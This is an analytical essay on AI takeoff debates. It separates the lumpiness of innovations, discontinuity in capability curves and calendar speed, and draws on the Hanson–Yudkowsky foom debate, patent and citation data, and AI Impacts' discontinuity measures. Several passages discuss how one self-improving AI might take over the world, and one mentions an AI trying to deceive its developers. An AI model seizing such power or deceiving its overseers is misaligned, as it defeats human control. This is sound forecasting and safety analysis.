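# Lumpiness, continuity and speed: three separate claims in arguments about AI takeoff

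## The takeoff debate and the three claims inside it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, including what happens in the world during that time. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how that period will go, and they usually frame the choice as "fast" or "slow" takeoff. Some of the disagreement is real, but some of it arises because writers mean different things by those two words.

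Two hypothetical worlds illustrate the problem. In the first, researchers find a thousand improvements a year, and each one raises the capability of the best AI system by 0.7 per cent. Over a year, these compound to a factor of about 1,070. In the second, one innovation every two years doubles capability overnight, and nothing else researchers try makes a measurable difference. Measured by the calendar, the first world has the faster takeoff, since the second needs about twenty years to gain what the first gains in one. But many people use "fast takeoff" to mean a sudden jump, such as the best system doubling in capability overnight. Only the second world has jumps like that, because capability in the first rises by about 2 per cent a day.

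The phrase runs together three claims:

- Lumpiness: a few large innovations supply most of the gain in what AI systems can do.
- Discontinuity: the overall capability curve jumps well above its earlier trend.
- Speed: capability rises a lot per unit of calendar time.

Progress is faster in the world of small improvements, where it isn't lumpy and the curve is smooth, than in the world of doublings every two years, where it is lumpy and the curve moves in jumps.

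The three claims are about different things. Lumpiness is about single innovations, where an innovation is one separable improvement, such as an idea, a method or a design change. Discontinuity is about whether the aggregate curve of progress jumps, and speed is about how fast that curve rises in calendar time. Judging either one requires a metric, meaning the quantity that stands for progress, such as a benchmark score, the length of task an AI system can finish, or economic output. The aggregate curve plots the best level any system has reached on that metric over time, so weaker systems can improve without moving it. If the metric is world output, the curve is the total instead. Judging lumpiness also requires a list of the innovations and an estimate of how much each one contributed.

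### From Good to Christiano

The idea of an explosive takeoff goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage and adds that many people have since questioned the "unquestionably". Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for this feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI.

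Good's passage doesn't estimate how long the explosion would last or how many inventions it would take. He did think it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. That forecast was wrong, which is evidence about when takeoff starts but little evidence of how it then proceeds. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an AI safety textbook from a French research centre, makes the same distinction between timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, and takeoff speeds, which concern what happens afterwards.

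The modern debate dates from late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks in a series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, later collected the posts in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson summarised the argument for it as follows. A machine intelligence can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, which humans cannot do to their brains. Its growth may be slow while it is dumb but speeds up as it gets smarter. A faster-growing system eventually wins whatever its initial disadvantage, and if its growth advantage is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world.

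Yudkowsky replied that applying any reasonable curve that fits the history of optimisation so far to an AI that feeds much of its output back into its own efficiency produces a threshold. The resulting curve is flat until the AI reaches a certain level of ability, after which it goes "foom", or rapidly improves itself. Hanson answered, among other things, that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so one small team is unlikely to take over the world.

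Hanson also gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10 per cent. That proposition combines several claims. "Single" refers to one project's local lead, meaning how far it is ahead of all the others. "Suddenly" could mean either a jump or a short period of calendar time. "Overwhelmingly powerful" refers to how far the AI gets. Somebody could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and a reader couldn't tell that from the two figures.

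Two later works gave the debate most of its current vocabulary. According to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by duration, with fast ones lasting minutes to days and slow ones decades or centuries. Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) defined slow takeoff by the order in which longer and shorter doublings of world output occur. So by 2018 "slow" had two precise meanings, one about how long takeoff lasts and one about whether the economy accelerates in stages, along with many looser ones.

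### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

Part of the trouble is that one side of the debate began as the denial of the other. "Hard takeoff" referred to a fairly definite picture, while "soft takeoff" could mean anything else, as Matthew Barnett pointed out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). If lumpiness, discontinuity and speed are treated as three yes-or-no questions, there are eight possible sets of answers. If hard takeoff means yes to all three, "soft" covers the other seven, three of which are fast. Some of the combinations may be unlikely in practice, but a successful argument against hard takeoff is not by itself a reason to expect a slow one. This is easy to forget because people used "soft", "slow", "gradual" and "continuous" interchangeably.

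Hanson, the best-known opponent of sudden takeoff, is the clearest case. His position is often called "slow", yet in June 2008, a few months before the debate, he forecast extremely fast growth in IEEE Spectrum. *Economics Of The Singularity* divides human history into eras of steady growth. Population doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers. In the industrial era, world output came to double about every 15 years. Each switch between eras multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. If machine intelligence brought a similar switch, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double in "a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so his range looks somewhat too short, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would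 be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

In the same article, Hanson gives the reasons that put him on the "gradual" side. He argued that most gains from innovation are small and come more from hands-on builders and users than from research laboratories. He also argued that systems with many interacting parts improve smoothly, so the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly. Between 1950 and 2003, no particular technology had much visible effect on world output. Given these views, one might expect him to predict that growth would stay smooth.

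Hanson thought innovation was mostly granular, but he still expected explosive growth, for two reasons. First, he allowed for a very lumpy exception, "a few exceedingly rare innovations" that change the growth rate of the whole economy, as agriculture and industry did. Second, he thought explosive growth did not require machines to keep getting smarter. Computers that did most mental work about as well as people would be enough, because factories could turn out capable workers far faster than families and schools can. World output would then rise almost vertically, while machine intelligence might hardly rise past the human level. Whether Hanson's future counts as fast therefore depends on the metric, but by world output, the one he cared about, it is about as fast as any economist has proposed in print.

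Barnett says it is inaccurate to describe Hanson as expecting slow growth in AI capabilities. On Barnett's reading, Hanson instead rejected the possibility that growth would be so uneven between projects that one would outstrip the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky understood this, but his wording could still spread the confusion. In 2013 he set out three scenarios, using a nuclear pile as an illustration. In a "fizzle", AI that reinvests its intelligence in improving itself gets rapidly shrinking returns, and life goes on mostly as before. In a "combustion", AI joins the world economy and raises its growth rate. In an "explosion", a single system reinvests its gains on such short timescales that it outpaces everyone else. He attributed the combustion view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed this, and described it as "a gradual, continuous increase" in economic growth, with doubling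 times that end up between a month and a year. That reasonably describes how the growth rate changes, but a reader who takes "gradual" to mean today's economy with a bit more software will underestimate the growth rate by a factor of 15 or more. Yudkowsky conceded that his scenarios were points on a spectrum that compresses several dimensions, which might vary independently.

Later popular accounts kept the shorthand. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described fast takeoff as "sudden FOOM" in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which merges the question of how long takeoff lasts with the question of whether it involves jumps. A year later, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he took back his use of "slow takeoff" while discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In that model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted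 by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down.

Raymond Arnold went further in a LessWrong post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He suggested that "slow" came to mean "smooth" partly by accident, because Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect takeoff to be both smooth and late. Arnold weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average. If AI improves smoothly, people can use each generation of it to help build the next, whereas in an abrupt takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. He offers this mechanism as a guess, but if he is right, the label "slow"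 is attached to the kind of takeoff that is faster on average.

### Pulling the claims apart

The first systematic attempts to fix the vocabulary came in 2019 and 2020. Barnett defined "continuous takeoff" as a trajectory, however steep, that is roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress. Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental", because a function can be mathematically continuous and still rise steeply. In 2020 Barnett catalogued about a dozen definitions of takeoff, because people kept surprising him when he asked what they meant by "fast" or "slow". At about the same time, Sammy Martin distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but fast. He argued that both camps expect very rapid improvement once AI reaches human level, and that they mainly disagree about what happens before then.

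Aryeh Englander drew the distinction most explicitly in *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (June 2020). He separates a sharp jump or change in the progress curve relative to its earlier course, the steepness of the curve whether or not it jumps, and the clock time that progress takes. He then asks which of these matters for several practical questions and gets a different answer for each.

A jump might warn people, though perhaps too late, and steep progress might warn them by visibly upending the world. Progress that is smooth, shallow and long could be the hardest to notice, because people get used to each change as it comes. Whether people have enough time to react depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts, but smooth progress would also supply nearly-as-advanced AI systems that could do a great deal of safety research in a short time. Englander thinks a jump to human-level AI, or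 just before or after it, would presumably allow one company or government to get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. With smooth progress over a short period, his answer is "maybe", because organisations can keep secrets for at least a few months. Over a long period, it is "probably not".

Englander's scheme overlaps with two of the three claims, discontinuity and speed. His jump corresponds to discontinuity, although his wording, "jump or change", would also include a curve that bends sharply upwards without a jump. His slope and his clock time are both measures of speed. They are closely related, since the slope between two fixed levels of capability determines how long it takes to get from one to the other. They seem to differ in the standard of comparison, because a slope can be steep compared with earlier progress even if the whole transition takes decades.

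His scheme leaves out the size of innovations. This matters little for reaction time, because people react to what AI systems can do and have little reason to care how many ideas went into them. It matters more for whether one project could get far ahead. In 2008, Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the factors that make the best competitor's product differ from the rest, because quality varies more between competitors when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Two fields could have equally steep curves over the same number of years, with one project holding the crucial idea in the first field and nobody holding more than a small share of the ideas in the second.

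## Lumpiness: how unequal the sizes of innovations are

Lumpiness is a property of a whole set of innovations, so one large innovation doesn't show that progress was lumpy. If there were hundreds of others just as large, progress was granular, meaning that each innovation supplied only a small part of the gain.

People use "lumpiness" to mean three things. Usually they mean that the sizes of innovations have a heavy tail, meaning that most are small but very large ones turn up often enough to make up much of the total. Sometimes they mean that there are few innovations. If a field needs only three ideas and each supplies a third of the gain, the sizes are equal, but each idea is still a big lump. And sometimes they mean that an innovation consists of pieces that are worthless until all of them are present. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, gave the first nuclear bomb as an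 example. Many improvements each added nothing to the maximum yield of a nuclear device until people put them together, and then the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

The bomb is an awkward case because the size of each piece depends on how we assign credit. Suppose it needed ten pieces. If each piece gets credit for what it added on arrival, the tenth gets all the credit and counts as one enormous innovation. If the pieces split the credit equally, they count as ten innovations of the same size. The *Lumpiness* page of Issa Rice's wiki compares the last piece to a missing gear. Rice thinks adding it could make capability jump even if no single insight was large, though that is a question about the aggregate curve rather than the sizes of individual innovations.

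### Putting a number on it

Rice also asks how uneven a distribution has to be before it counts as lumpy. Would a bell curve do, or does it take a heavy tail? Is anything short of perfect equality enough? No cut-off seems natural, so it is more useful to say how lumpy something is than whether it is lumpy. Two measures work even on short lists. Here are two invented fields with ten innovations each, sized by the points they added on some benchmark, with a total of 100 points in both:

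- Field A: 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6
- Field B: 70, 12, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5

The simplest measure is the share of the gain that comes from the top tenth of innovations. With ten innovations, the top tenth is the largest one, which accounts for 14 per cent of the gain in field A and 70 per cent in field B.

The other measure is the effective number of innovations, which is how many equal-sized innovations would be just as concentrated. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, where each innovation's share is its gain divided by the total gain. In field A the squared shares add up to 0.106, so the effective number is 9.4. In field B the largest innovation contributes 0.49 and the other nine bring the sum to 0.511, so the effective number is 2.0. The field with three equal ideas has an effective number of 3, so this measure also reflects lumpiness that comes from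 having few innovations.

For long lists, economists often use the tail exponent. They fit the power law N = k/Vᵃ to the largest values, where N is the number of innovations worth at least V, k is a constant and a is the exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 3, one in eight innovations worth at least $1 million is worth at least $2 million. If a is 0.7, about five in eight are.

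When the exponent a is below 1, the total value of innovations depends heavily on the largest one. If innovations are sorted into bands by value (one to two million, two to four million, four to eight million, and so on), each step up doubles the value of an innovation and divides the number of innovations by 2ᵃ. Each band therefore adds less to the total than the band below it if a is above 1, and more if a is below 1. With a below 1, the average also never approaches a fixed value as the list grows. In a pure power law with an exponent of 0.7, the total averages only about 3.3 times the largest item, however long the list is.

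All these measures depend on the unit of size. Suppose ten innovations each double the capability of the best system, taking it from 1 to 1,024. Their proportional gains are all equal, so the effective number is 10. Their absolute gains are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so the last one supplies half the total and the effective number is 3. Absolute gain also favors innovations that arrive late, since any of the ten would have added 512 if it had come last. Proportional gain therefore seems the better choice for a quantity that grows exponentially.

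### Hanson's argument

Hanson set out his case most directly in a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The main reason to expect one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest is that AI progress might arrive in unusually few, unusually large packages.
2. In innovation generally, most of the value comes from many small innovations.
3. AI is not special in this respect, and computer science and AI have followed the usual pattern so far.
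4. So no team is likely to find a lump that puts it far ahead.

Premises 2 and 3 are checkable factual claims about the sizes of innovations. Whether the steps are small is a separate question from whether small steps prevent a local lead.

Hanson accepts that lumps exist. He names nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions, and in a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias he said a single innovation can make a big difference to one firm's product. But any one innovation matters much less to a nation, and Hanson thinks human-level AI would be more like a nation than a product, because it would have to handle almost every mental task that matters to an economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he also cited a graph of the best locomotive's performance at each date since about 1800. The graph isn't perfectly smooth, but as he remembers it, the biggest jumps are a small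 fraction of the whole. He also argued that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work.

In the 2016 post he asked people who disagreed to build a dataset of software projects and innovations, and to find in it a group of AI programs that was both unusually lumpy and unusually broad in scope. A reader replied with a small example from Arimaa, a board game at which a program had recently beaten the human champion. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. Elo is a rating scale on which a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so it measures proportional gain. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, together around 40 per cent of the gain. A few others added 25 to 35 points each, and many were small. One could call this pattern either lumpy or granular, so Rice's problem arises here too.

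Hanson's own work points to a weakness in premise 3. He has long made an exception for the rare innovations that change the growth rate of the whole economy. In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he calls improvements in how people find and spread innovations "meta-innovation", and says that almost all of it so far came in four huge lumps: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. If AI takes over much of the work of research, it looks more like a meta-innovation than like a better locomotive, and Hanson's account of history then suggests lumpy progress. He might answer that all four lumps seem to have been better ways of spreading innovations, whereas automated research would mainly be a way of creating them. He also notes that language, writing and computers look like big meta-innovations but didn't visibly change the growth rate when they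 arrived.

### What patents and drugs are worth

Economists have measured the money value of innovations, which bears on premise 2. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) surveyed the owners of German patents filed in 1977, collected patent royalties from American universities, tracked investments in start-up companies, and reused earlier estimates of the profits from new drugs. They fitted the tail exponent to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

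| Data set | Number in sample | Share of value in top tenth | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents, US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences at six US universities, four separate years | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Venture-backed start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
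| Technology companies after a stock-market listing | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

In the first row, 77 patents held 88 per cent of the value and the other 695 shared 12 per cent. On average, a patent in the top tenth was worth about 66 times as much as one outside it. Most of these innovations were therefore small, but a few supplied most of the value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, counting innovations gives a very different picture from adding up their value, so people can use the same list to argue that innovation is granular, because most innovations are small, or that it is lumpy, because a few hold most of the value.

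Hanson's premise is stronger than the first statement, since he says that most of the *value* comes from small innovations. If "small" means outside the top tenth, the evidence is against him in every sample except the drugs of the early 1980s, where the top tenth accounted for 48 per cent. If "small" means small compared with a whole industry or economy, the evidence supports him much better, because even the best of the 772 German patents had little effect on German output. His argument about AI needs a meaning between these two, in which the largest innovations are small compared with the total gain in AI capability over the period when one team might pull ahead. None of these data sets measures that.

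There are other reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI. Patent data leave out the small, unpatented improvements made by builders and users. Hanson thinks these make up most innovation, so a complete list might be less lumpy. On the other hand, the German survey covered only patents whose owners had paid renewal fees for the full term, and adding the many that lapsed would presumably make the list more unequal. The results also depend on what counts as a single innovation. Scherer and colleagues suggest that drugs look less unequal partly because several patents often protect a single drug, so each drug counted as one innovation already combines several.

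Financial returns also depend on more than technical merit. When Scherer and colleagues followed 53 listed technology companies, the exponent for the top quarter fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 at the end of 1995, while share prices moved roughly in a random walk. Much of the inequality therefore built up after the companies had their technology, and a good part of it was probably market luck.

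The exponents are uncertain. Scherer and colleagues found, as Scherer had in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996), that a lognormal distribution usually fits the full range of values better than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many random factors multiply together. A lognormal can be very unequal, but its average is always finite, so the strange behaviour of exponents below 1 would eventually stop. For drugs, *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) gives an exponent of about two-thirds, while Scherer and colleagues got 1.22 and 1.36 from the same underlying research, so the estimates fall on opposite sides of the dividing line at 1.

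Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used methods designed for extreme values and concluded that the distributions look lognormal overall but have fat tails. Their exponents were around 0.7 for the financial returns to patents but between 3 and 5 for the number of citations patents receive. If citations rose with value in a regular way, exponents of 0.7 and 3.5 would mean that a patent had to be 32 times as valuable to get twice as many citations. So even if citations track the size of innovations, they greatly understate the differences in size.

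### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It was also simpler than its predecessors, with one neural network instead of two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky wrote that the result favoured his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson.

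Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson had emphasised accumulated knowledge and specialised components, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI to need parts from many companies, but a single laboratory was ahead with a simple design. Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that nobody bothered to compare them with professionals any more. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, and that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

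Hanson replied that one large event shouldn't much change anybody's estimate of a distribution. A terrorist attack as large as 9/11 should barely alter the estimated distribution of terrorist attacks, and the same is true of one big earthquake and the distribution of earthquakes. He allowed that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AlphaGo was "a lump" but didn't think it was out of line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

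The strength of this reply depends on which distributions are in dispute. An innovation large enough to be in the tail has about a 20 per cent chance of being at least ten times the tail's minimum size if the exponent is 0.7, 10 per cent if it is 1, and 0.1 per cent if it is 3. Seeing one such innovation therefore only doubles the odds of 0.7 against 1, but it multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 3 by about 200. Hanson already accepted that big lumps sometimes happen, so he was right to change his view only a little, whereas someone who had thought they never happen should have changed theirs a lot. Even that person should discount the evidence somewhat, because people picked out AlphaGo Zero as the most striking result among many projects, and the largest of many draws tends to be large.

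Part of Yudkowsky's evidence, that computer Go went from amateur to superhuman play in two years, is about speed rather than lumpiness. That progress would be just as impressive if a hundred small improvements had produced it. To show that AlphaGo Zero was a lump, one would need a list of the other advances in computer Go and an estimate of how much each had contributed.

### The citation test

Yudkowsky complained in a podcast with Sam Harris that he couldn't see what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson answered in his March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. He reasoned that larger advances get more citations, and that the inequality of citations is remarkably constant across research fields. So if progress in machine learning is much lumpier than progress elsewhere, its citations should be more unequal too, but he expected that they would not be.

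Hanson took the constancy from a 2018 article in the journal *Science*, but Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had already reported it in 2008, in *Universality of citation distributions*. They compared fields as different as developmental biology, where the average paper receives about 39 citations, and aerospace engineering, where it receives about 6. When they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions nearly coincided, and one lognormal curve with a variance (σ²) of 1.3 on the logarithmic scale fitted them all. Cybernetics, the only computer science category in their sample, also had a variance of 1.3.

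That curve is far from equal, since it implies that the top tenth of papers get about 44 per cent of the citations and the top hundredth about 12 per cent. Hanson told AI Impacts that citations are "not that lumpy" because the most cited papers hold a relatively small fraction of the total. That is a fair description of the top hundredth but hard to defend for the top tenth. He is clearly right about single papers, as the most cited astronomy paper of 1999 in the sample had 1,028 citations out of roughly 176,000, or 0.6 per cent.

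Later work weakened the claim that every field has the same curve. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) examined 184 fields and included papers that nobody had cited, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. If the curves were identical, about 10 per cent of the papers in each field would be among the top 10 per cent overall after rescaling. In 55 fields the share was below 9 or above 11 per cent, whereas chance would produce about 13 such fields. Crystallography had 7 per cent, and the materials science of paper and wood had 14. The fit was much better without the uncited papers, though still not perfect.

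*Science of science* (2022), a review, describes how Radicchi and Castellano made the citation curves of nearly all fields match. They divided each field's citations by a constant and raised the result to a power, choosing both numbers separately for each field. But raising citations to a power changes how unequal papers are, so a field that needs an unusual power has unusual inequality. Hanson's test can therefore give different answers for different fields, which it must do to be useful. However, Waltman and colleagues found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations over three years instead of ten. A test of recent machine learning has to use short periods, for which an unusual result is least informative.

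Hanson himself raised another objection, that citations may depend only on a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then get the same multiple of the average number of citations whether it was revolutionary or merely the best of a dull year, and every field would have the same citation curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted to see evidence for it, but he suggested that data on the value of patents in different fields might be more directly relevant. Radicchi and colleagues also warned that a citation often doesn't reflect the merit of the cited work, and isn't meant to.

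An Overcoming Bias reader objected that companies keep some of their best work secret, so it never gets cited. Hanson answered that people who call machine learning lumpy base this on published results, so there must be enough of them to test. Another reader suggested that AI will become lumpy only once it can improve itself, in which case past citations can't tell us whether it will. The citation test can't rule this out, but by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky couldn't use AlphaGo Zero as evidence either.

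The closest thing to a result so far is in a study of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper gets them all. The coefficient was about 0.60 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. The 2008 curve has a Gini coefficient of about 0.58, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because Lu and colleagues looked at the citations made in each year, not the totals that one year's papers build up.

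Hanson expected nothing unusual, so the rise is some evidence against his view. But Lu and colleagues didn't compare computer science with other fields on this measure, and they attribute the rise to researchers crowding into one approach. When thousands of newcomers work on the same topic, its founding papers collect citations even if they contributed no more than earlier breakthroughs did.

Rice also asks a more basic question about the test, why AI would need to be lumpier than other fields. If research in general is already heavy-tailed, machine learning could be typical and still have large lumps. The test can show whether AI is unusually lumpy, but Hanson's conclusion also requires that the usual amount of lumpiness be too little to put one team far ahead.

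## Continuity: when a capability curve counts as jumping

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no gaps, however steep it is. By this standard, an AI system that went from the ability of a preschool child to far beyond any human in 24 hours would have improved continuously if it passed through every level in between. But the aggregate curve, which tracks the best system so far, stays flat until somebody produces a better one, so it has a gap at every new record, however trivial. The mathematical definition is therefore no use in this debate, since under it a 24-hour takeoff is continuous and a 0.1 per cent improvement is not.

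Some researchers still think it matters whether capability truly jumps or only rises very steeply. Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), argues that if capability is continuous, in-between systems must exist, such as an AI that tries to deceive its developers but is bad at it. Developers could learn from such systems and stop before building worse ones. A reader asked whether this would make any practical difference if the whole rise took 24 hours. Kulveit thought it would, because developers who were watching could halt partway, and because a system that learned so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors. But developers could only halt partway if they had time to notice the problem and react.

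### Sizing a jump in years

The definition that most people in the debate now use comes from Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last updated substantially in 2020, a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

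size = (new record − old record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the old record

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) illustrates a jump with suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by 503 metres, about 134 years of progress at the old rate. Two years had passed since the previous record, so the bridge was 132 years ahead of the old trend, the figure given in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*.

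AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. Catching up doesn't count, because the formula subtracts the years that have passed. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, if a field stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress in a day, the size of the jump is zero.

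Discontinuities are measured in years of past progress, so the same improvement counts as a smaller jump in a faster-moving field. On a metric that doubles every year, a system 100 times better than the previous best is only 6.6 years ahead of trend, which isn't even a moderate discontinuity. A reader of Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) considered the similar case of a secret trillion-dollar AI project. It would have cost about ten thousand times as much as the projects of the time, but training compute was growing so fast that it would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend. A fast-moving field can therefore go through changes that most people would find very abrupt and still show no discontinuity.

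The definition covers jumps in level, but progress can also jump in rate. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is nearly a pure jump in level. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Land-speed records are nearly a pure jump in rate. They rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle, when they began to rise by 164. But no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records, because the fast ones came so close together.

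The difference matters because a jump in level gives a fixed head start, while a jump in rate gives one that keeps growing. If a field jumps 20 years ahead of its old trend and then returns to its old pace, it is still 20 years ahead a decade later. If its pace instead becomes ten times faster, it is nine years ahead after one year and 90 years ahead after ten.

Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often come together. In 1987, physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, when the record had been around 30. That jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends out of 38 in which the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls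 this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

Recursive self-improvement would mainly affect the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but that a fast enough loop would look much like one to people living through it.

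### Four choices that can change the answer

Anyone who sizes a jump this way has to choose a metric, a scale, a past trend and an interval between measurements.

Whether a technology counts as a jump can depend on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean, which took the fastest ships about nine days. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words still arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. Readers of Sempere's post ran into the same problem with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), ten times as many as the largest language model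 of a few months earlier. But its error at predicting text seemed to roughly fit the trend from smaller models.

Equal progress means equal amounts on a linear scale and equal percentages on a logarithmic one. The figure of 132 years for the George Washington Bridge is based on a constant gain in metres per year. In *George Washington Bridge*, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) compares the spans by ratio and calls the new one "virtually double" its largest predecessor. The record grew by an average of 1.1 per cent a year from 1826 to 1929, and at that rate a bridge 1.89 times as long is only 54 years early. The bridge is therefore a large discontinuity on a linear scale but a moderate one on a logarithmic scale. Nuclear weapons are a large discontinuity on either scale. Explosive power per unit weight had risen about fourfold in a thousand years before 1945, and the early atomic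 bombs were about 2,250 times as powerful by weight as the best earlier explosives. That is roughly 5,600 years of progress at a constant percentage rate and about three million at a constant absolute rate.

Whether a curve jumps also depends on the shape of the trend one expects. Measured against linear or exponential trends, the British navy's largest warships made 17 jumps of 10 to 100 years between 1637 and 1876, 11 in tonnage and 6 in weight. They made none if the expected trend is a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical at a fixed date. With a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend also falls from about 400 years to 11 or 13. As Grace notes, the ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the hyperbola became vertical in the late 1860s, when it implied ships of unlimited size. This made the hyperbola a terrible forecast, although it fits the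 past very well.

World output over the past 10,000 years raises the same problem on a larger scale. Hanson describes it with one exponential for the farming era and another for the industrial era. On a logarithmic scale these are two straight lines, the second 60 times steeper than the first, and the Industrial Revolution is an abrupt break. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, perhaps because a larger economy supports more people who have ideas. The simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting 10,000 years before the curve becomes vertical, the first doubling takes 5,000 years and the ninth takes about 20. On this curve the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth acceleration. The historical estimates are too rough to rule out either description, though growth since about 1970 has fallen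 well short of a hyperbola.

Two people can agree on every fact of economic history and still disagree about whether it contains a break. If AI caused growth to explode, someone who sees a hyperbola in that history may call it a return to trend, while someone who sees exponentials would call it a new era.

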